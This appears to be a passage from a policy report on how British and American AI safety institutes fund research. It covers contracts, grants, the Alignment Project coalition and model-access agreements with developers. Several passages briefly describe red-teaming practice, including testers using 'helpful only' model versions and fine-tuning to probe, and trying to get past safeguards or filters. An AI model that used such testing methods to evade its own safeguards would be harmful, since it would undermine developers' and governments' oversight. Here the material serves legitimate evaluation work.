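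Competition ought to lower the price. Faculty's contract was only £630 above the bottom of the advertised range, which fits this, though the range may also have allowed for extra work that AISI never ordered. But buyers of research often give price little weight. The DSIT call-off that drew the most bids was for research and evaluations on models' cyber abilities and their ability to act on their own. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), DSIT gave quality 70 marks out of 100, price 20 and social value 10, which covers wider benefits to society such as jobs or training.

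Suppose the cheapest bidder gets all 20 marks for price, and a bidder that charges twice as much gets 10. If they score the same on social value, the more expensive bidder wins if it gets at least 11 more marks for quality. So DSIT was willing to pay far more for work that its assessors thought clearly better. This is sensible when a poor evaluation could lead the government to underestimate a danger, but it again requires assessors who can recognise good research.

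The contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research nonprofit, in July 2025. DSIT received 18 tenders for it, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. A month later, DSIT received only two tenders for UK AISI's £5 million contract to supply study participants. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, won it. UK AISI expected each uplift study to involve an average of 200 people for about four hours each, and some of the studies of how AI affects its users could need 25,000 people. Many organisations can propose research on AI agents, but few can recruit on that scale, so opening a contract to competition doesn't always attract many bids.

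### How far AISI has moved towards competition

DSIT's notices give the following terms for twelve contracts connected with AISI.

| Supplier and work | Date of award | Value | Route | Tenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, AI safety research | September 2023 | £487,325 | Direct award | 1 |
| Gryphon Scientific, analysis and research | January 2024 | £267,618 | Direct award | 1 |
| Pattern Labs, cyber evaluation and advice | January 2024 | £195,434, later £293,151 | Direct award | 1 |
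| Turing Innovations, red teaming | March 2024 | £160,750 | Direct award | 1 |
| Pattern Labs, safeguards research | September 2024 | £459,875 | Call-off | Not stated |
| Faculty, safeguards survey | October 2024 | £298,630 | Call-off | Not stated |
| Smarter Society, evaluation fund | October 2024 | £2.3 million | Call-off | Not stated |
| Mila, International AI Safety Report | Spring 2025 | £720,000 | Direct award | Single supplier |
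| Rethink Priorities UK, cyber and autonomy | July 2025 | £2.5 million, up to £5 million | Call-off | 18 |
| Prolific, study participants | August 2025 | £5 million | Call-off | 2 |
| SaferAI, review of AISI's methods | October 2025 | £63,543 | Direct award | 1 |
| RAND Europe, critical infrastructure | December 2025 | £348,959 | Call-off | Not stated |

All four contracts up to March 2024 were direct awards. Six of the eight contracts from September 2024 onwards were call-offs, and these account for more than nine-tenths of the money. AISI seems to have moved to competition after the rush of its first months.

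This is tentative, partly because the twelve are only some of AISI's contracts. FutureHouse, Imperial College Projects and Deloitte, for example, had others. The later purchases were also larger on average, and governments usually face stricter rules on large contracts. DSIT might also have run competitions in 2023 if it had bought work of this size then.

A call-off may not involve competition between firms, either. Contracts Finder, one of the two government websites that carry these notices, defines a call-off as a "mini-competition or direct purchase" from an approved list. The closing dates and Faculty's advertised price range suggest that DSIT invited bids, but it did not publish how many bids it received for four of the six call-offs.

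The Rethink Priorities contract drew 18 bidders, but Find a Tender, the other website, lists it under awards "without prior publication of a call for competition", the same heading as Faculty's first contract. Anyone who counted contracts by this heading would make the opposite mistake and count a competition as a direct award.

Competition also did not always bring in new suppliers. Faculty and Pattern Labs both had direct awards before they won call-offs. They may have been the best firms for the work, which would suggest that the direct awards were good choices. But those awards had also given them months of paid work in which to learn what AISI wanted, while a new bidder would have had to guess.

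If the total since September 2024 also includes a DSIT contract for AI testing outside AISI, slightly more money went through direct awards than through the six call-offs, counting only the first £2.5 million for Rethink Priorities. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) announced the contract in January 2026, a four-year direct award of £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement. The laboratory would set up a centre to develop tests for AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and help companies that check such systems.

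A direct award to a national measurement laboratory is easier to defend than most, because no other British body has the same job. DSIT also followed the newer Procurement Act 2023, which requires a buyer to publish a transparency notice before signing a direct award. It published that notice at 10:39 on 7 January and the award notice at 11:10. DSIT could not sign until 19 January, which gave competitors twelve days to object, but it had clearly already made its decision.

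The notices contain mistakes. DSIT published the Prolific contract under the title "5000000" and the SaferAI contract under the title "Justification", with a weighting of 100 for technical quality and 100 for price. One website dates the first Pattern Labs award to 15 January 2024, while the other gives 9 February, the day the notice appeared. The amounts and suppliers are probably reliable, but the dates are not reliable enough to support conclusions based on a difference of a few weeks.

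### Intermediaries

In late 2024, AISI wanted to buy many evaluations from outside groups. Each separate purchase would have required a specification, bids and a contract, perhaps for a few weeks' work by two or three researchers. DSIT instead hired an intermediary, Smarter Society, to administer a fund. This left the ministry with one contract to manage and let small teams sell evaluations without first joining a government list.

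The contract was worth £2.3 million and ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. DSIT had allowed for up to £5.3 million. The fund was to support tests of dangerous abilities, as well as research on whether models refuse harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse.

Most of the £2.3 million was probably for the evaluators, since the full amount would be a very high fee for five months of administration. But DSIT described the contract only as "the administration of this evaluation fund" and did not publish how much was the fee and how much was to be passed on. The award notice names Smarter Society but not the groups that wrote the evaluations. It appeared on 9 October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the contract ended.

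In *AI Strategic Business Partner*, AISI looked for a company to help it contract a series of evaluation partners, with an emphasis on "flexibility and pace", and so stimulate the market for safety research. Using an intermediary for this is reasonable if AISI's researchers still decide which evaluations are worth buying, because otherwise a company hired for administration would be making scientific decisions.

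Subcontracting has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa worked on the safeguards survey, but their contracts were with Faculty. AISI at least knew whom it was relying on, because its order form named them both.

### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Mila is also partly an intermediary, hiring and paying the technical writers, designers and proofreaders who produce the International AI Safety Report. The report is a review of the evidence on AI risks by experts from many countries. Mila's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairs the report, and AISI provides its secretariat.

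DSIT argued that the contributors had to be accountable to Bengio and that only a contract through his organisation, Mila, would create a direct link. It also argued that Mila had the expertise to recruit them. The second argument is weak, because several universities and research institutes could find qualified writers. The first is stronger, but it follows from earlier decisions by a minister to appoint Bengio directly and extend his appointment for another year.

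The contract may still be a reasonable one. Mila had already helped deliver an interim report in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025, and a new organisation would have had to assemble much the same group of people under the same chair. DSIT also recorded that it had assessed possible conflicts of interest. But if the government wanted to test whether another organisation could produce the report better or more cheaply, it would have to do so before choosing the next chair.

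AISI also depends on Avella Security, in this case to keep existing work going. In June 2026 DSIT (2026) gave the company a short contract to continue its "specialist security and programme delivery support" at AISI. The ministry said the work had to continue without a break to maintain the programme's outputs. It published its transparency notice on 16 June and the award notice six days later.

An institute can come to depend on a consultant gradually. The consultant learns how the institute's systems work, the staff get used to asking the consultant, and by the end of the contract nobody else can take over immediately. The institute then has to rehire the same firm or accept a gap. It can avoid this by starting a new competition several months before the contract ends, or by requiring the firm to train permanent staff.

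DSIT had tried the training with Avella, giving the company a three-month direct award of £98,736 in October 2025 to pass on its cybersecurity knowledge to a permanent employee (DSIT, 2025). Stotles, which republishes public contract notices, later showed the value as £164,560. That is exactly five times the original monthly price of £32,912, so the handover probably took two months longer than planned. DSIT did not name AISI in the notice, and the work may have been in another part of the ministry. But the case shows that even a contract meant to make a supplier unnecessary can lead to more work for that supplier.

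The legal ground for the October award was that changing suppliers would bring in incompatible services and cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". This applies less clearly to a security consultant's advice than to a computer system that only its maker can repair, because other consultants can give advice too, even if they need some weeks to learn the details.

### Basic ordering agreements in the United States

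In the spring of 2025, NIST knew that the American institute would need tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, but not which tests, how many or when. It therefore chose a basic ordering agreement. An agency uses one to settle general contract terms with a supplier before it knows the requirements, quantities and prices, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. The supplier gets paid work only when the agency places an order.

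NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) was a competition open to all firms, and the agency planned to sign contracts with several. It used simplified procedures for commercial services. NIST published its answers to firms' questions, changed the description of the work and extended the deadline to 17 June. It warned that it still needed approvals under the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting programme, and could cancel the purchase without reimbursing firms for the cost of bidding.

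The approvals must have come through, because on 15 August NIST announced five suppliers, a day after making the awards:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research nonprofit in Ohio
- Deloitte Consulting, part of the firm that also wrote chemistry and biology questions for AISI
- Frontier Design Group, a small company in Virginia
- SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit
- Signature Science, a scientific consulting firm in Texas

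The agreements run for one year, and NIST can extend them four times by a year each.

This approach is slow at first. NIST placed an order with SecureBio on 17 October, four months after bids had closed. Later orders should be faster because the terms already exist. The agency can also set the price once it knows what it wants, instead of paying a supplier to guess in advance. Its choice is limited to five firms, but that still leaves alternatives if one is busy or has recently worked for the developer whose model needs testing. The firms also have different strengths. Signature Science (2025), for example, offers laboratory uplift studies and red teaming by specialists in chemical and biological threats.

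Suppliers carry more of the risk. SecureBio cannot hire three biologists on the basis of an agreement that may bring in no orders. A large organisation like Battelle can move people to other projects while it waits for orders, so the arrangement probably suits large organisations better than small nonprofits.

Britain has used something similar for routine security work. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* covers penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. DSIT arranged a single "draw down" contract through an existing government purchasing arrangement so that the institute could order tests as needed.

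For tests of models' cyber abilities, NIST used another existing arrangement, one for cybersecurity and privacy support. In September 2025 it ordered a year's work from Analygence, a Maryland company, to develop evaluation tasks, according to HigherGov, a database of American public contracts. Only small businesses could compete, and two did. The order was worth up to $2,095,338, which HigherGov estimates would fund about 13 full-time workers.

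NIST pays Analygence for hours worked, which makes sense when nobody can say how long it will take to write a good test. The government therefore bears the cost if the work goes slowly. A fixed price for each finished task would put that risk on the company, but would give it a reason to write easy tasks quickly.

### Why a ceiling is not money spent

The agreements with the five suppliers have a stated ceiling of $3 million, which is the most that the government may order under them. NIST could have signed the agreements and spent nothing.

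NIST first places an order under the agreement for a particular piece of work. It then obligates money to that order, meaning it legally commits the sum. It pays the supplier later, as the work comes in. By December 2025 NIST had obligated $331,800 to SecureBio, all for the October order. That was 11% of the ceiling, and SecureBio may have received only part of it by then.

It is also unclear whether the five suppliers share one ceiling. NIST gave $3 million as the "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" in a notice that covered all five. But Federal Compass lists a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio's agreement, and the official record for Battelle's lists the same amount. Five separate ceilings would add up to $15 million, though the total limit may be only $3 million. If the limit is shared and NIST uses all four extensions, the average would be $600,000 a year, which is small even beside the American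 centre's regular $10 million a year.

The figures for Analygence show the same gap. By December 2025, about a quarter of the way through the year, NIST had obligated $813,700, or 39% of the maximum. It could add the remaining $1.28 million later or add nothing more.

The gap between a contract's total value and the money obligated so far is larger for longer contracts. OrangeSlices AI's *GBS beats out 19 to win NIST Artificial Intelligence Standards Development* reports a four-year order for help with AI standards and risk management, which may be unrelated to CAISI. At the time of the report, NIST had obligated $1.75 million of the $7.26 million total. That is about a quarter, as expected if the agency commits roughly one year's money at a time.

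British notices don't list obligations, so the difference is harder to see. DSIT valued its Rethink Priorities contract at £2.5 million initially and £5 million in total. The twelve contracts in the table therefore add up to £12.9 million or £15.4 million, depending on which value is used for this one. Neither sum shows how much DSIT has paid.

The published value can also be too low. The first Pattern Labs contract was listed at £195,434 in February 2024, and by April it was worth nearly £100,000 more. The Turing Innovations contract was originally too small for Find a Tender, where DSIT publishes its larger contracts, and appeared there only after a change raised its value.

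## Grants and pooled funds: how governments pay for open research

Governments usually give grants for research whose results they cannot specify in advance. AISI could tell Deloitte what a good set of chemistry questions should contain, but it could not write a specification for a method of keeping a future AI system under control. AISI has opened three grant programmes since 2024, and the largest combines public money with money from charities, investors and AI developers.

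### How a grant differs from a contract

A grant is typically neither an unrestricted gift nor a contract, AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), answering a question from an August 2025 webinar. A grantee has to report on its progress and keep to an agreed plan, whereas a gift comes without conditions. Unlike a contractor, a grantee also proposes its own project.

The clearest difference is who owns the results. Under DSIT's published standard agreement for grants it funds itself, the organisation that receives the grant owns everything the researchers produce. The government gets a permanent, free licence to copy, publish and sell the work, but the organisation can still use it. Researchers may also spend grant money on publishing their results. However, AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and the source of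 the money, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results.

DSIT can stop paying, or demand some or all of the money back, if it thinks a project is not making satisfactory progress. If the problem can be fixed, it must first give the researchers a chance to fix it. Whether a negative result counts as poor progress depends on how the two sides wrote the project's performance measures. A team that promised to test a method on three models has kept its promise even if the method fails on all of them, unless it also promised that the method would work.

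DSIT also keeps considerable control over the research question. It can change the scope of the agreed activities or the size of the grant by giving reasonable written notice, while the grantee may not change the activities. DSIT reviews each grant every month, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice.

Legal form does not reliably distinguish grants from contracts. DSIT's grant agreement is legally binding, like a contract, but in the *Standard Terms and Conditions* of DESNZ, the British energy ministry, the ministry and the organisations it funds declare that they do not intend to create contractual relations.

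### AISI's first two grant programmes

AISI announced its Systemic Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The grants were for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets, transport and other systems that society depends on as they adopt AI. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment of more than 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers reduced the list to 82, which an expert panel then judged, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. AISI chose the final 20.

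Each project received up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. Fewer than 7% of applications succeeded. In one project, a researcher at the University of Nottingham set out to develop ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. In another, a team from Glasgow and Edinburgh studied the privacy risks of AI in wearable devices.

These were seed grants, meant to get research started. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) had an entry on how to apply for a second phase, but by the summer of 2025 AISI was encouraging people who had missed out in the first phase to apply to the Alignment Project instead.

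The Challenge Fund, which AISI opened in March 2025, is harder to classify as either a grant or a contract. It offered universities and nonprofits worldwide between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. The research was meant to address four AI security challenges, and AISI particularly welcomed proposals in its own priority areas (AISI, *Grants*). Shortlisted applicants would typically spend two weeks revising their proposals with an AISI researcher, known as a research sponsor. Grant recipients had to report against agreed measures and attend regular progress meetings. The fund also had a notice on Contracts Finder, in which AISI (2025) gave the procedure as "Other: GRANT" and listed the same day as the start and end of the contract.

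The Challenge Fund differed from a research contract in two ways, although its terms looked much like those of a purchase and were in some ways stricter than DSIT's 2024 contract with Pattern Labs. Applicants chose what to propose, and AISI was willing to consider good ideas outside its priorities. They also had to offer research that would not happen without the money. That condition would be odd in a contract, because a buyer who needs a report does not care whether the supplier would have written it anyway. The evaluation fund that Smarter Society ran under contract was closer to a purchase despite its name, because AISI wanted the evaluations for its own collection.

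The Challenge Fund was a grant programme, but the funder had a lot of influence over the research question. A researcher who wants money will usually choose a subject on the funder's list, and two weeks of advice from the funder's own expert will probably bring the proposal closer to what the funder wants.

### The Alignment Project's coalition

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund more research into AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. More backers joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million.

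| Type of backer | At the launch in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI; UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Anthropic; Amazon Web Services (AWS) | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Charities, philanthropic funders and investors | CIFAR, a Canadian research charity; Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; the Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

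The backers offered three types of support. Researchers could apply for a grant, typically between £50,000 and £1 million. They could also apply for computing credits, which let them use a company's data centres without paying. AWS offered up to £5 million in credits. Credits are useful because experiments on large models can cost more than a university department can afford, but researchers cannot use them to pay salaries. Finally, private investors could invest in companies working on alignment in exchange for a share of the business.

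Researchers make one application to the pooled fund, and any of several funders may pay. The terms vary among successful applicants. According to AISI's *How to apply*, DSIT's agreement is not open to negotiation, and other funders may issue their own. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, compared with six to 24 months for the fund in general. ARIA (2024), a British agency that funds ambitious research, includes a schedule of royalty percentages in its standard grant agreement, so a researcher funded on those terms might owe it a share of later earnings. DSIT's agreement has no such schedule.

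DSIT pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has paid for the work. A researcher's January salary would go into a claim in the first half of February, and DSIT has 30 days from approving the claim to pay it, so the money might not arrive until late March. A university can easily wait that long, but a nonprofit with three employees may find it difficult. AISI could make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

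### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%, about the same as for the Systemic Safety Grants. The winners came from eight countries.

Most rejections came at the first stage, where around 700 applicants failed, compared with 41 at the second. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and three in five of those won funding. First-stage applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, another 500 to set out what they would deliver and when, and 200 to justify the budget. AISI's research sponsors judged the quality of these proposals. The published timetable allowed one week for this, although they may have taken longer because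 of the number of applications.

Shortlisted applicants then had about a month to work with a research sponsor on a full proposal. The sponsor did not sit on the final assessment panel, because AISI did not want sponsors to argue for proposals they had helped write.

If the whole £27 million goes to the 60 projects, the average is £450,000 each. The average in cash would be lower, about £367,000, if the total includes the full £5 million of AWS credits. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total and almost half of the £12 million added in February.

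The fund is large for its field but small by most other standards. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, so the £27 million fund would cover about five months of the institute's spending. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the sum a rounding error compared with what the industry spends on developing AI, and questioned how seriously the companies and the government were taking the effort.

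### What the money pays for

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. Its two main components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them, communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should not pursue goals of its own, since a system without goals has less reason to deceive anyone. The project also includes a way to track where information from the web came from and how far to trust it. AISI lists Bengio among the advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus, so LawZero has a close tie to the fund.

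Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many different sets of weights can do well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. This matters for safety because two models with the same test scores may behave differently in a new situation. Silverstein and a colleague had already designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project tests it on larger models and examines whether researchers can use it to steer training towards safer results.

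A third group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, is applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. Part of its work concerns memory, because a designer can make an AI system forget something but can't do that to a person. For example, a company might let another firm's AI system inspect a secret design, then have the system forget it if it decides not to buy. The group wants to know what new ways of controlling behaviour this creates.

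AISI's February 2026 announcement described what these researchers planned to do, and it is early to judge the results. A project that started that month and ran for the full 24 months would finish in early 2028. Theoretical work may also take years to affect how developers train their models, if it ever does.

### The second round

AISI planned to open the next round of applications in summer 2026, and ministers repeated this plan in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By 13 August, however, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason for the change, but expected to offer other academic grants.

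A lack of money is one possible explanation. In February the government said the £27 million was available for research, but by August AISI said it had already been awarded to more than 60 projects. If the first round used all of it, a second would have needed new contributions. AISI's staff may also have had too little time, since every shortlisted proposal needs a research sponsor for several weeks and the funded projects need supervision.

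The change matters most to researchers whose work needs more than one grant. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals and reapply in later rounds. A university can hire a researcher for 18 months with a single grant, but it is unlikely to build a permanent alignment group if it does not know when the next call will open.

### Delegated grants in Canada and the United States

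Canada has delegated much of the choice of projects. When it set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, it assigned research proposed by academics to CIFAR and projects directed by the government to the National Research Council, a government research organisation. This is close to the difference between a grant and a contract. CIFAR already knew the country's AI researchers and had experience of funding them, so the institute did not have to build a grants office first. However, the government has less say over what researchers funded through CIFAR study. The Canadian institute and CIFAR also back the Alignment Project.

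In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST gave $20 million to TRAILS, a consortium of four universities that studies trustworthy AI. TRAILS passes some of this on in smaller grants. In August 2026 it awarded just over $515,000 to five projects, an average of about $103,000 each (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). The recipients all worked at the consortium's own universities, and the deputy director of TRAILS co-leads one of the projects, a study of why people react differently to the same AI failure. Research centres often fund their own members in this way, which is quick but prevents outsiders with better ideas from competing.

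The NSF has also combined public and charitable money. In 2023 it opened a programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, with funding from Open Philanthropy. A philanthropic funder may have strong views about which AI risks matter most, and could influence a research field by paying for work on those risks. But it has no model to sell, so it has less to lose than a developer if the research shows that a popular model is unsafe.

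### What developers get for their money

Four of the Alignment Project's 16 backers (Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) build AI models or belong to companies that do. The February announcements give OpenAI's contribution but not Anthropic's or Microsoft's, so they show only that the developers' combined share is at least OpenAI's 21%.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a safety method used by one of these companies does not work. If the rules let the company score proposals, it could give this one a low score. It could also decline to contribute to the next funding round. Or the researcher might expect this and propose a less contentious project, and nobody would know that the company's money had influenced the choice.

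In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that its grant did not influence the existing selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. The dates are consistent with this, since applications closed in September 2025 and decisions were due in November, but the government did not announce OpenAI as a backer until February 2026. However, Anthropic and AWS had been part of the coalition since its launch, and OpenAI would be part of it from the start of a second round.

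The published rules allow developers more influence over grants than OpenAI's statement suggests. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. A panel independent of the research sponsors judged the full applications against set criteria. Each funder in the coalition could also "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final decisions would follow from these reviews. Applicants had to let AISI and its partners process the data in their forms. A developer in the coalition could therefore have read and scored a proposal to study its own models.

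The guidance does not limit how much a funder's score counts, nor does it exclude developers from scoring research that affects them. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but did not say how. The right to score does not mean that any developer used it. A charity or a foreign government might have wanted that right for ordinary reasons, such as checking that a project met the conditions on its own money.

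Public reviewers only partly choose the projects. AISI's own researchers did the first review, where about 94% of the rejections happened, and this probably limited the developers' influence more than any written rule. The Systemic Safety Grants had a clearer procedure. Outside reviewers assessed the applications, then an expert panel with a named chair did, and AISI alone made the final decision.

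Developers could also influence research without scoring anything, by funding some subjects and not others. The fund's focus on alignment is weak evidence of such influence, because AISI chose the subject before OpenAI joined, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, considered the field urgent and short of resources. Alignment research does serve developers' commercial interests, since a model that reliably does what its users want is a better product. They have less commercial interest in research on how AI affects workers or personal privacy, both of which the Systemic Safety Grants covered.

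Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, warned in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) against depending too much on foreign technology companies that might gain undue influence over how Britain governs its data. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. His warning applies more to the computing credits than to the cash, since researchers who build their experiments on one company's systems may find it inconvenient to switch.

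A public fund still keeps developers further from the decisions than a programme they run themselves. In August 2026, for example, the American developer Thinking Machines Lab set the terms of its own grants, which offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its product Tinker. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists research directions the company finds promising, although applicants may suggest others.

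Without OpenAI's money, the Alignment Project would have funded about 12 fewer projects of average size. AISI could keep accepting such contributions and answer much of the objection to them by showing developers only the final list of winners. OpenAI already describes its role in roughly this way, so it would have little reason to oppose this limit.

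## Agreements without payment: access to models, shared research and consortia

Public institutes pay for test questions, volunteers and laboratory time, but developers usually lend them unreleased models for free. In return, the institutes offer expertise, among other things. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, only bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have the knowledge needed to test for national security risks.

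The parties also exchange data, such as the attack strategies that CAISI was to receive from a Gray Swan competition. Both gain in reputation as well. The developer can tell customers that a government has tested its model, and the institute becomes more attractive to researchers who want to work on unreleased systems.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

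### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What it is | What the parties have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | A developer lets a public institute test its models, often before release | The developer provides the models, usually voluntarily, and the institute protects the company's secrets |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | An American federal laboratory and an outside organisation carry out a defined piece of research together | Each contributes the staff, equipment or data it promised, but the laboratory may not pay its partner |
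| Consortium membership | Many organisations join a group that a public body runs | Members accept common terms and contribute expertise or tools |
| Secondment | An employee works temporarily for another organisation and keeps the original job | The employer releases the person, the host supervises the work, and the two agree who pays |

A CRADA imposes the most definite duties. By law, the laboratory must keep its partner's trade secrets confidential, and it can withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint research from the public for up to five years. A secondment mainly binds the person who moves. When the Collective Intelligence Project lent its two co-founders to the Taskforce in 2023, the government gained their time but no right to the nonprofit's other work.

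### What a developer lends

The US AI Safety Institute announced the first American access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each was a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend to do and normally cannot be enforced in court. NIST did not announce how early the institute would receive the models, which versions it would get or how long it would have them.

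In 2024, UK AISI said that testers need both the version of a model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the helpful-only version explains how to make a toxin and the release version refuses, the tester knows that only the safeguards prevent the release version from answering, and can spend the remaining days trying to get past them.

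AISI also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on AISI's own examples), as someone with bad intentions might. It wanted to talk regularly with the developer's testers and see their results, so that it could check its findings against theirs.

Testing time is often short, so AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report's format before the model arrives. In 2024 it was considering running most tests on a proxy, an earlier model similar to the one the developer would release. This would give testers more time, but a late round of training could add an ability the proxy lacked, and nobody had settled how similar the two models had to be.

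### Where the testing happens and who sees the results

Testers can often work over the internet, sending questions to a model on the developer's computers. The developer keeps control of the weights but could also record the questions. If the questions ended up in its training data, the next model might do well only because it had seen them before. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. In return, it limits information about each model to a named list of staff who need it, and gives every company and every pre-release test a code name.

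AISI reports its findings to the developer before release. In 2024 it was still deciding how much to reveal, because a developer needs to know how testers got past a filter in order to repair it, but might use a full account of their method to prepare for the next test. Findings about national security are even harder to share, because the explanation may contain secrets that the company's staff are not cleared to read.

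In the United States, results also reach other agencies. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and its newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret information. These details come from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026).

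The developer does not have to act on what the testers find. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model gave useful help with a nerve agent, the developer could delay the release, add a filter or go ahead anyway. Going ahead would be risky for a company that wants government contracts or fears regulation.

### From two developers to five

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda.

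*Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, notes that the authorities did not disclose what they had changed. The two announcements give some idea. In 2024 the institute planned joint research on safety risks and ways to reduce them, and planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. In 2026 CAISI emphasised national security, classified testing and international competition in AI, and did not mention Britain. White House officials later told CAISI to take that announcement down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

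By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. That is a lot for a small centre, but the total probably covers more than pre-release tests, because NIST seems to have counted assessments of models already on the market. CAISI did not list the models. The value of the total also depends on how thorough the evaluations were, since the government would learn much less from 40 short automated tests than from 40 examinations by specialists.

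Some agreements cover research as well as testing. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests, which look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system. Microsoft and AISI will study safeguards and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. A developer can contribute both a model and knowledge of how people use its products to such research.

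A month after the announcement, President Trump created a second route to unreleased models with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers may let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they give early access to "other trusted partners", including companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Thirty days would be enough for AISI's first two levels of testing and perhaps some red teaming, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial.

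This route is also voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones it covers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

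### How access ends

NIST did not announce an end date or notice period for any of its access agreements. A developer can stop giving access without either by not offering its next model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

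AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute therefore kept its relations with both companies but had access to only one of the two models before release.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners such as Britain.

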